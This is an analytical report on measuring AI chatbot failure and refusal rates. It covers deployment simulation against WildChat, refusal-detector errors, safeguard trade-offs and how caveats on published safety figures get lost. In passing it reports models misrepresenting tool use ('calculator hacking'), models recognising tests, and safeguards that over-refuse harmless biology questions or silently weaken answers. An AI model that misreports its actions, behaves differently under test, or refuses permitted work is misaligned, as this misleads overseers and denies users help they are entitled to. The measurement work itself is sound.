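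WildChat users had a plain chat window, so few of their conversations call for tools, and a model has fewer chances to misreport a web search. Some tool-related failures still appear, though. In what OpenAI named calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. This behavior appeared in the regenerated WildChat replies about as often as in production. However, the production data in this test came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. WildChat would probably do even worse for coding agents.

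### Replaying recent conversations

WildChat accounts for only part of the error. The companion paper describes the full method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, and applies it to recent production traffic instead. The team draws user messages at random from conversations with the current model and keeps each conversation up to that message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and a judge with fixed instructions scores it. After the release, the team runs the same judge on the new model's real traffic to check the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, including 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

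For the three models that Williams and colleagues tested both ways, the average error was 1.75-fold with recent production data and 2.44-fold with WildChat. So even a developer with nearly ideal data gets the rates wrong by a factor of almost two on average. The table shows five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4. The researchers finalized the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at its production results.

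| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly predicted a threefold rise, while the one for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Across all 20 categories, the median error was about 1.5-fold. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5-fold, with a worst error of only about fivefold. The researchers had predicted in advance that their method would beat this assumption, and overall it didn't. However, the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is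 most useful.

This suggests that a developer could help outsiders with little effort by publishing the production failure rates of its last model. Those rates would probably be a better starting point for judging the next model than anything an outsider could compute from WildChat.

The researchers also separated two sources of error by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. Because the conversations were the same, any difference from the real GPT-5.4 rates had to come from the simulation. Simulation error accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues mainly suspect that this was because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is the cleanest measurement here of a pure coverage gap, the error that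 comes from using conversations that are a few months old and involve the previous model.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) compares simulated deployment with OpenAI's usual safety benchmark, which consists of difficult production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 cases, the production rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases and the benchmark in seven. Models can also recognise many other kinds of test, and may behave differently as a result. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of the tests from a range of standard evaluations, but it labelled only 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

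Rare behaviours are beyond the method. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

OpenAI already uses these estimates when it releases models. It introduced them as a pilot in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in March, which says OpenAI "piloted an additional check" on a sample meant to resemble production traffic.

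OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break the harassment policy. Unlike most published safety figures, these estimates have their caveats close by. Beside them, OpenAI warns that the method is "still experimental" and sometimes has significant biases. It also explains that the figures describe the model alone, so it expects lower rates in production, where other safeguards catch some of the bad replies.

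### What only OpenAI can check

OpenAI's production samples are also partial. Williams and colleagues included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, where cautious users might well ask sensitive questions. The reported errors therefore measure how much WildChat differs from this filtered traffic, and WildChat could differ more from OpenAI's full traffic.

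The judge's errors can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies. A failure that never happens would then have a measured rate of 10 in 100,000 both on WildChat and in production, and would count as a perfect prediction. Many of the measured rates are about this low. OpenAI had validated its judges for earlier system cards, and the partial agreement on model rankings suggests that not all the flags are false. But outsiders would need to read production conversations to know how many are.

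Outsiders also have to trust the arithmetic. While analysing their results, the researchers found they had recorded GPT-5.2's production rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The mistake had made their method look better than it was, and they corrected and disclosed it. An outsider without the production data would have had little chance of noticing it.

When Sheahan and Carroll hid a model's private reasoning from the judge, as it would be hidden from an outside evaluator, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The exception was concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

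There is no production comparison for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models in invented scenarios, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical. However, this only compares one test with another, and Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both may mostly reflect a model's general quality. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than others, since its users were talking to ChatGPT.

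### Two classifiers tuned on WildChat

OpenAI's 19 categories don't include refusal or over-refusal. The closest comparison is in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's classifiers for blocking content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper reports the share of queries blocked as a refusal rate, but strictly it is a flag rate, because it leaves out requests that the chatbot itself declines.

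The researchers adjusted two of these systems to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat. In their first week in production, the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one refused 0.038%. The WildChat rate was therefore 1.4 times the production rate for the older system and 2.6 times for the newer one.

Both errors are small compared with those in OpenAI's study, and both are in the same direction. But two systems with identical rates on WildChat differed almost twofold in production, so a developer can't apply one classifier's conversion factor to the next. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, whose users may have asked for different things. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the number of conversations behind any of these rates, so a reader can't calculate confidence intervals. They also don't say whether the WildChat rate counts queries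 or whole conversations.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Outsiders can get closer to production traffic if the developer runs their questions for them. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the method. The researchers wrote a fixed list of questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation in a sample. Software counted the multiple-choice answers and clustered the open-ended ones, and Claude then described the clusters. The researchers received the counts and descriptions but never saw a conversation.

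Each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. All the users had free or individual paid plans, so the samples exclude companies' team accounts and software that calls Claude directly. METR's sample was further limited to users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. It included conversations from before and after a model release so that METR could compare usage in the two periods.

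To protect privacy, the system dropped any cluster with too few users or conversations, so rare behaviour could vanish from the results. Anthropic also redacted or removed clusters that described how people got around its safeguards. These and other removals affected only 3% to 4.3% of conversations in each study, but those conversations might have been especially interesting to a safety researcher.

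Anthropic acknowledges that the clusters have limits. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. It also tends to describe behaviour in the worst light, so it might label a correct, unhedged answer "overconfidence". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Earlier checks found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, but those checks covered only conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises against using clusters for strong claims about how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead. A question such as "Did Claude decline the request?" could in principle produce a refusal rate from 250,000 real conversations, provided someone had checked Claude's answers against human ones.

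That check is difficult because the partners couldn't read Claude users' conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, whose conversations they could read. But WildChat has more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude. An unrepresentative sample can therefore mislead a developer about its judge's accuracy as well as about the rate, so a developer that has validated its judge on public chats still needs a caveat about measurement.

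The early findings include little information about rates. Oxford's researchers found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include how often Claude refused. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known times from an earlier study of developers. Neither group had finished its write-up when Anthropic announced the results.

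### Putting a number in a coverage caveat

Coverage caveats usually name the people or conversations in a sample without saying how much the gaps matter. For ordinary chat failures, evaluators can now estimate this. Suppose an outside evaluator finds 20 failures in 100,000 WildChat replies from an OpenAI model. The Wilson interval is 13 to 31 per 100,000, but an error of the average size OpenAI found would put the production rate at about 8 or 49, and a factor of 11 in either direction gives a range from about 2 to 220. The caveat could read: "This rate was measured on public chats from 2023 and 2024. In OpenAI's tests, 95% of such estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate."

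A developer that replays its own recent traffic can make stronger claims. With the median error of 1.5-fold, an estimate of 20 corresponds to a production rate of about 13 or 30. The developer should also mention the worst case, since an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would mean a true rate of about 420.

The evidence on a classifier's flag rate supports only a rough statement, such as "WildChat overstated the production rate by factors of 1.4 and 2.6 for two earlier systems", because two systems from one company are too few to establish a range.

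For many other behaviours, no number for the gap is justified. WildChat is clearly less reliable for failures that involve tools or long tasks, but the published figures conflict on how much less. Nothing here measures the gap for a chatbot's own refusals, for over-refusal, for business customers or for failures rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Caveats on figures for these behaviours should say that the size of the gap is unknown, and evaluators shouldn't apply the factor of 11 from ordinary chat.

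## What partial data can tell about refusal rates

The judge in the invented pilot marked six of 400 conversations as refusals, a rate of 1.5%. That rate doesn't show whether the chatbot turned away people planning a crime or people asking about their medication. Two chatbots that each receive 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, could both refuse 150, even if one refused every harmful request and the other refused none of them.

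| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests (out of 100) | 90 | 30 |
| Refusals of permitted requests (out of 9,900) | 60 | 120 |
| Refusal rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Over-refusals as a share of permitted requests | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Over-refusals as a share of all refusals | 40% | 80% |

The two chatbots have the same refusal rate, but Chatbot A is better on every other measure. The last two rows are easy to mix up, since a critic could accurately say that 40% of A's refusals are mistaken while the developer reports an over-refusal rate of 0.6%. To fill in the table, someone has to judge the requests as well as the replies. The harmful requests that got an answer are the hardest to find, because there are only 10 among the 9,850 requests A answered.

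### Messages, conversations, sessions and users

If a chatbot refuses 0.05% of messages and the refusals are independent, a conversation of 20 messages has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9995²⁰) of containing at least one refusal. Someone who sends 1,000 messages has a 39% chance of getting at least one. In practice refusals cluster, because people often stay on the topic that caused the first one. The share of conversations with a refusal would therefore fall between 0.05% and 1%.

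Sessions are the least standard unit, since a session can be a two-minute chat or an afternoon's work by a coding agent. If refusals are independent and 5% of sessions contain at least one, the chatbot refuses about 0.26% of messages when sessions have 20 messages, and 0.026% when they have 200. If customers move to longer sessions, the session rate will rise even though the rate per message hasn't changed. A developer that publishes a session rate should also publish the typical session length.

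### Partial answers and substitutes

Counting refusals made most sense when models either complied or refused. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes how the company moved away from this binary approach with GPT-5. The new training is based on the model's reply rather than a guess about the user's intent. It penalises replies that break OpenAI's policies, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards safe replies for being helpful. A reply that declines but explains why and offers alternatives can earn some of that reward.

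In OpenAI's example, a user asks for exact electrical specifications for setting off fireworks. The older o3 model answered in full. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier. Its reply opened with an apology, so a keyword search would count it as a refusal, although a licensed organiser might find it fairly useful. Without the apology, the search would have counted the same general advice as an ordinary answer.

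A fall in the refusal rate from 3% to 1% after such training could therefore mean that the model gives more full answers or just more general advice. OpenAI reports a safety score and the average helpfulness of safe replies, and GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 on both. These measures are more informative than a refusal count, but the helpfulness score leaves out unsafe replies, so it may cover different prompts for the two models.

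Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, often hands a request to another model instead of refusing it. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Anthropic calls this "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which seems right for most questions. The share of requests handed over is a flag rate, not a refusal rate, because Opus may then answer in full or refuse.

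According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the safeguards initially also weakened some answers without notifying the user. This affected people who wanted help training advanced language models. Anthropic switched to an open handover within days, after strong criticism. An outsider counting refusals would have missed all of these weakened answers.

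### How refusal detectors miscount

Many researchers detect refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used this method on models whose internal features they had amplified to make them refuse more often. They checked their detector against an independent judge on 160 replies, half of them refusals. Of the 47 replies the detector flagged as refusals, 46 were correct, a precision of 97.9%. But it missed 34 of the 80 refusals, so its recall (sensitivity) was only 57.5%. It typically missed soft refusals, such as a reply that objects to a harmful stereotype without saying "I cannot".

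In that test the detector would have reported a refusal rate of 29% when the judge found 50%. In ordinary traffic it might overstate the rate instead. It wrongly marked one of the 80 non-refusals, so its specificity was 98.75%. Among 10,000 conversations with 150 refusals, a detector with these error rates would catch about 86 refusals and wrongly mark about 123 other conversations. It would report a rate of 2.1% instead of 1.5%, and its precision would fall to 41%. One false mark is too little evidence to estimate the specificity reliably, so the direction of the error is uncertain. The detector's recall could also be better on a normal chatbot, because the altered models produced a lot of repetitive nonsense at the strongest settings, where the detector agreed with the judge only half the time.

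Small details of how a detector finds refusals can greatly change the measured refusal rate. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, gave three small open models prompts about American and North Korean people, many of them with a history of mental illness. In one of their two datasets, they asked the models what action to take on matters such as housing assistance, and 91 of the 360 replies were refusals. The first version of their search found only 71, because it looked for a straight apostrophe in "can't" and the other 20 replies used a curly one. All 20 were replies to North Korean prompts, so correcting the search raised the ratio of the North Korean refusal rate to the American one from 1.15 to 1.76.

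Partial refusals can change the result just as much. In the other dataset, the models refused 43 of 180 North Korean prompts and 20 of 180 American ones. But they also opened their answers with a disclaimer about being an AI for 28 American prompts and only eight North Korean ones. Counting those disclaimers as refusals would bring the totals to 51 for North Korea and 48 for America, and the gap would almost disappear. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for replies that disclaim and then answer. An auditor limited to two categories should at least publish the refusal rate both ways.

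### When refusals drop out of other results

Refusals also distort other measurements. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) tested whether language models could screen protein sequences for danger, using 100 safe stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to judge 94 of the 200 (57 stand-ins and 37 harmless sequences), so the ones it did judge were not representative of the set. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 stand-ins and 18 harmless sequences. The share of stand-ins that each model "caught" depends almost entirely on how the researcher counts the refusals.

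| Treatment of refusals | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 5% | 38% |
| Count them as "safe" verdicts | 2% | 11% |
| Count them as "dangerous" verdicts | 59% | 82% |

Counting refusals as "dangerous" makes the models' results look better, but it also means that Sonnet would block 37% of the harmless sequences and Opus 18%. How refusals should be counted depends on what happens after them in practice. If the laboratory stops the order, the last row applies. Ali and colleagues also separated refusals from technical failures. Another model, DeepSeek, returned nothing for 65 sequences, and counting these as refusals would have made its refusal rate look almost as high as Sonnet's.

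Kashif and colleagues found a similar problem in bias audits, which often discard refusals before scoring. All 154 refusals in their two datasets came from one model, Llama 3.1. When they put the refusals back, none of their seven scoring tools identified the difference in refusals between nationalities. One dictionary of biased words treated polite refusals as clean text, so including them made the group that the model refused more often look less badly treated. Another appeared to detect the gap, but only because it listed "can" as an offensive word and split "I can't" in two.

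Each tool scores one reply at a time, so even a better dictionary wouldn't have revealed a gap that exists only between groups of replies. Auditors can find the gap if they keep refusals as a result and report the refusal rate for each group. The study is good evidence that common tools miss such gaps, but all the refusals came from one small model, so it provides little evidence of how large the gaps are in current chatbots.

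### Averages and subgroups

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a much larger gap between topics for Fable 5, a leading model. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score on a broad set of tests only slightly, to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. This means the safeguards stopped the model from answering more than a third of those questions. A chemist might therefore find the model unusable, even though someone using it for accounting would hardly notice the safeguards.

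A small average increase in refusals across production traffic can hide a large increase on one topic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on Claude.ai traffic from classifiers trained to block information about chemical weapons. If chemistry made up 1% of that traffic (an invented figure) and all the additional refusals fell there, the refusal rate for chemistry would have risen by 38 percentage points. No one can rule out such a concentration from the average alone.

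A pilot provides even less information about subgroups. If 2% of the 400 conversations concern health, that is only eight conversations. Even if the model refused none of them, the true refusal rate for health questions could be as high as 31%. A developer that cares about a particular group should oversample it, as Pinterest does with content that looks risky.

Even a large number of test cases may cover very little variety. Ali and colleagues also built a system that screens plans for editing genomes, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are treated as independent, the upper limit on the rate of wrongful refusals is 1.03%. But the researchers had generated the plans from three templates, and 280 differed only in the name of a gene. If the three templates are treated as the independent units instead, the upper limit is 63.2%. Ali and colleagues published both limits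 and made no claim about real use, as a pilot report should. The zero counts only outright refusals, and the system can also hold a plan for human review.

### How often Claude Fable 5 stops harmless requests

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it openly chose to over-refuse, warning that the safeguards would stop some innocent requests. It said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, a figure it attributed to early data without giving a sample size or defining a session. Because the figure includes both correct and mistaken triggers, it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm, not an estimate of it. At a rate of 5%, a person with 20 independent sessions would have a 64% chance of at least one trigger.

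Biology users fared much worse than average. In launch week, Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" and was moved to the weaker model, but the same question got a normal answer a few days later. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

The protein question is a debatable case of over-refusal. Anthropic's policy at launch was to hand over most biology and chemistry requests, so the classifier was arguably following it, but Anthropic calls such cases false positives. If over-refusal means declining what the policy allows, a developer can reduce its over-refusal rate by allowing less. Anyone publishing a rate therefore needs to name the policy as well as the model version.

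Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*, reported that it returned at the start of July with a new classifier that might cause more false positives. The 5% figure therefore describes an older system. Anthropic later published reductions rather than new rates, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1*.

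| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Under 5% of sessions | All triggers, correct or mistaken |
| August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology-related handovers in Anthropic's testing |
| September 2026 | 85% fewer | Triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine |
| September 2026 | 60% fewer | False positives in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |

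The two biology figures describe different things. Research requests still went to another model after the August update, so the figures can both be right only if those requests made up almost none of the earlier handovers. That is plausible, because far more people ask about their symptoms than about virology, but Anthropic hasn't published the breakdown.

The cybersecurity figures are harder to reconcile. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times, 70 of them mistakenly. Removing 60 interventions could remove from 30 to 60 of the mistakes, a reduction of 43% to 86%. Anthropic also changed the rules to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so some of the interventions that disappeared had been correct under the old rules. The classifier may therefore have improved by less than 60%.

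These cuts can't be applied to the original 5%, which is the share of sessions with a trigger, because neither cut measures a change in that share. A Claude Code session whose interventions fall from five to two is still a session with an intervention. Applying the cuts anyway would give 0.75% of sessions if every trigger had concerned biology (an 85% cut) or 2% if every trigger had concerned cybersecurity (a 60% cut), but neither figure would be a reliable estimate. The reductions are good evidence that Anthropic made its safeguards less strict, but they don't provide a current false-refusal rate.

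### Weighing wrongful refusals against wrongful help

Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions at first because misuse could be catastrophic. The reasoning can be written as a rule. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, H the cost of wrongly helping and R the cost of wrongly refusing. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

q × H > (1 − q) × R, which is the same as q > R / (R + H)

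If wrongly helping is as bad as wrongly refusing, the developer should refuse any request with more than a 50% chance of being harmful. If wrongly helping is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 1%. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and refusing almost everything in a topic can make sense.

People will disagree about how much harm a wrongful refusal does. It may matter very little to a student with homework but a lot to a nurse with a patient. The harm also depends on what the system offers instead. If handing a request to a weaker model is only a fifth as bad as refusing outright, the 1% threshold drops to about 0.2%, which justifies more blocking. This is an advantage of offering a substitute, but it also makes it easier for a developer to tolerate an inaccurate classifier.

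A developer considering looser safeguards needs to know what share of the requests it would newly answer are harmful, and one considering tighter safeguards needs the same figure for the requests it would newly refuse. The rule doesn't include the overall refusal rate, which influences how many people a decision affects but can't show whether to loosen or tighten the safeguards.

### Loosen, tighten or collect more data

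Suppose all six flags in the 400-conversation pilot are real refusals, and staff judge all six requests harmless. By the exact form of the rule of three, the true harmful share of refused requests could still be as high as 39%. This is below the 50% threshold that applies when refusing a harmless request and answering a harmful one are equally bad, so the pilot could support loosening a rule about, say, mild swearing. But it is far above the 1% threshold for more serious topics. Meeting that threshold would take about 300 refused requests, none of them harmful, which means about 20,000 conversations at a refusal rate of 1.5%.

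Even the case for loosening refusals on swearing is weak. Given the judge's error rates, only about two of the six flags were likely to be real refusals. Two harmless requests are consistent with a harmful share of up to 78%, which is too high to justify loosening even if refusing a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one. The evidence is weaker still if one volunteer made most of the requests.

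The case for tightening depends on the other 394 conversations. Even if staff read them all and found no harmful help, the true rate could still be about 0.76%. Suppose a stricter setting would stop all harmful help but also refuse another 1% of ordinary conversations. If harmful help is 100 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, tightening is worthwhile when more than 1 conversation in 10,000 contains harmful help. The pilot would be consistent with a rate of zero and with a rate 76 times that threshold, so it doesn't support tightening either.

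The remaining option is to collect more data, which also has a downside. Suppose the team thinks there is an 80% chance that only 0.2% of the refused requests are harmful, and a 20% chance that 5% are. The table shows the gain from each choice per 1,000 refused requests, counting a wrongful refusal as a loss of one point and help with a harmful request as a loss of 100.

| Choice | If 0.2% are harmful | If 5% are harmful | Average |
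|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current setting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loosen now | +798 | −4,050 | −172 |
| Find out first, then decide | +798 | 0 | +638, minus the cost of finding out |

Loosening is probably right in this example, but the developer shouldn't do it yet, because the unlikely case is bad enough to outweigh the likely one. Running the study first is best as long as the study and the refusals during the delay together subtract less than 638 points per 1,000 requests. The team should also check whether any result it could realistically get would change its decision, because otherwise collecting more data would waste money and users' patience.

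### Early looks, and users who react

Teams rarely wait for the planned sample before looking at the results. Suppose a change has no effect, the true refusal rate stays at 1%, and the team checks each new batch of 100 conversations. Each batch has a 37% chance of containing no refusals. A team that declares success at the first batch without refusals has a 90% chance of doing so within five batches.

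Proper statistical tests have a milder version of the same problem. If a team runs a standard 5% test on the accumulated data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm is about 14%, or about 19% with ten looks. The simplest remedy is to fix the sample size in advance. A team that needs to look early for safety reasons can use a stricter test each time, such as a 1% test at each of five looks, which keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5%.

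How users react to refusals also affects the data. Imagine that 200 people ask a permitted question and the chatbot refuses half of all attempts. If everyone who gets a refusal rephrases up to twice, they send 350 messages and 25 people never get an answer. If everyone gives up after the first refusal, they send 200 messages and 100 people never get an answer. The refusal rate by message is 50% in both cases, so the rate doesn't show how many people went unanswered. Developers can count those people only if they link each user's attempts. Even then, someone who rephrases may be clearing up a misunderstanding or hiding a harmful purpose, so a later answer isn't always a success.

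A chatbot's refusal rate can fall when users it often refuses stop using it. Suppose 10% of its conversations are with nurses, and it refuses 20% of those and 1% of the rest, for an overall rate of 2.9%. If half of the nurses' conversations move to a competitor, the rate drops to 2.0% although the chatbot hasn't changed. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. His account doesn't show how many people left, but it is a good reason to track returning users alongside refusals.

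### Changes that a pilot can justify

Some decisions need hardly any data. One confirmed handover of "What is protein?" shows that the safeguards can stop a harmless question, and engineers can start fixing the problem before they know how common it is. A pilot can also show that a detector misses soft refusals, that nobody has defined a session, or that one topic needs a larger sample.

Before changing the safeguards themselves, the developer can run the new classifier alongside the old one without acting on the new one's decisions. Staff then read the requests that the new classifier would have let through and calculate what share were harmful, which is the figure the rule requires. This exposes nobody to new risks, but it can't show how users would react, and it still relies on staff recognising harmful requests.

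If the results are good, the developer can try the change on a small share of users. On a chatbot with a million conversations a week and a refusal rate of 1.5%, a trial with 1% of users would cover about 150 requests in the first week that the old setting would have refused. If staff read them all and find nothing harmful, the upper limit on the harmful share is 2%, and after a second clean week it is 1%. If 5% turn out to be harmful, the trial will have produced seven or eight harmful answers in a week, compared with 750 if every user had received the change. The developer should assign whole users to the trial rather than single conversations, so that someone refused under the old setting can't rephrase the request under the new one. It should decide beforehand what result would end the trial.

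A developer can end a staged trial and restore the old setting within minutes, but it can't take back instructions that someone has already copied. For topics where a single wrong answer could contribute to mass casualties, a pilot of 400 conversations can't justify even a 1% trial. A pilot that small also can't justify a permanent rule, a ranking of developers or a claim that the chatbot treats all groups of users alike.

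## Published figures followed from source to reader

Limits like these help only readers who know about them, and most people see a safety figure somewhere other than the document that first reported it. Anthropic, OpenAI and METR have each published a figure that appears in enough later versions to show what happens to its caveats. Anthropic's is the 0.38% increase in refusals from its chemical-weapons classifiers. OpenAI's is an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of planning suicide. METR's figure concerns capability, not safety, but it had very wide error bars and a very large audience.

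### Anthropic's 0.38%

Anthropic announced the classifiers in a web post in February 2025. In the body of the post, the company wrote that they raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38%, but that "this was not statistically significant in a random sample of 5,000 conversations". The opening paragraph, well above that sentence, mentions only "a 0.38% increase in refusal rates" and omits the sample size, the sampling method and the lack of statistical significance.

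| Document | Description of the 0.38% | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Web post, February 2025 | An increase, not statistically significant, in 5,000 random conversations | – |
| Abstract of the 2025 paper | An "absolute" increase in refusals on production traffic | Gained "absolute"; lost the sample size and the significance |
| Paper of January 2026 | "a refusal rate of 0.38% on production traffic" | An increase became a total |
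| Web post, January 2026 | An increase in refusals "on harmless queries" | The increase came back; random traffic became harmless queries |

Adding the word "absolute" was an improvement. If Claude refused 2% of conversations without the classifiers (an invented rate), an absolute increase of 0.38% would bring the total to 2.38%, while a relative one would bring it to about 2.01%. Sharma and colleagues also kept the sample size of 5,000 conversations in a chart caption, so someone who read only the abstract would have no reason to suspect that the figure came from so few.

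The most serious change came in the 2026 paper. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals caused by the classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues described it as the earlier system's refusal rate, which suggests that Claude declined 0.38% of all requests. Their paper also drew the opposite conclusion from the figure. In 2025 it was evidence that the classifiers "maintain deployment viability", whereas in 2026 it had, along with the extra computation, "limited the deployment viability of their system". Standards may well have risen in between, but both papers used the same measurement.

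The change to "harmless queries" is subtler, and Anthropic had already used similar words in 2025, just before the sentence about the random sample. The sample contained whatever users asked, and few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so almost all of it must have been harmless. But some of the conversations that the classifiers stopped may have been harmful, because the classifiers were meant to catch the rare exceptions.

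### Could 19 conversations be chance?

An increase of 0.38% in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. The 19 is a net figure, the number Claude refused only with the classifiers minus any it refused only without them.

Anthropic's error bars treat the two refusal rates as if they came from separate samples. With the invented baseline of 2%, Claude would refuse 100 conversations without the classifiers and 119 with them. The 95% intervals would run from 1.6% to 2.4% and from 2.0% to 2.8%, so they would overlap, and the interval for the difference would run from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of almost 1 point. By this method, 19 conversations could easily be chance. (Overlap is a crude test even for separate samples. A rise of 0.6 points would be significant here, although the error bars would still overlap.)

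But Anthropic appears to have run both systems on the same 5,000 conversations. In that case the right comparison is a paired one, which uses only the conversations whose result changed. If the classifiers made no difference, a changed conversation would be equally likely to go either way. The table shows three ways to get a net increase of 19.

| Refused only with the classifiers | Refused only without them | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the classifiers did nothing |
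|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | About 1 in 260,000 |
| 30 | 11 | 0.4% |
| 60 | 41 | 7% |

The same 19 conversations can therefore be overwhelming or rather weak evidence of an increase, depending on how Anthropic ran the test. A classifier can only block replies, so if both systems used the same replies from Claude, no conversation could go from refused to answered, and the first row would apply. If Claude wrote a new reply each time, some borderline requests would have changed in each direction by chance.

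The increase was probably real. Sharma and colleagues had set the classifiers' thresholds to allow up to 0.5% more false positives on multi-message WildChat conversations, so their design would produce a rise of about this size. If all 19 changes went the same way, the Wilson interval for the increase is 0.24% to 0.59%. In that case, "not statistically significant" was the wrong caveat, and "somewhere between a quarter and three fifths of a percentage point" would have been better.

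Outsiders can't settle this because the paper's main text omits the three numbers they would need: the baseline refusal rate, how many conversations changed in each direction, and how many of the newly refused requests deserved a refusal.

### An 87% drop, or 32%, or 97%

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's January 2026 web post, then used the 0.38% to calculate another figure. It reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the new system, "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system". The arithmetic is correct, but the two rates measure different things.

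The 0.05% figure is the share of queries that the new classifiers flagged in Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a shadow deployment, meaning the flags didn't block anything. Anthropic left the word "shadow" out of its web post, so readers could easily think the system had refused real users.

A flag rate includes requests that Claude would have refused anyway, which a net increase leaves out. This makes the new system look worse, so the true improvement could be larger than 87%. The difference in units makes it look better, because the 2025 test used a sample of conversations while the 2026 paper counts queries. If a typical conversation has ten queries, a flag rate of 0.05% by query could mean that between 0.05% and 0.5% of conversations contain a flag. At 0.5%, there would be no improvement.

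The two papers contain other figures that Anthropic could have used for the comparison.

| Earlier figure | What it measures | Apparent drop to 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Net increase in refusals, chemical weapons only | 87% |
| 0.073% | Queries refused by a later version of the old design, all four weapon types | 32% |
| 1.74% | False positives of the improved 2025 system, all four weapon types | 97% |

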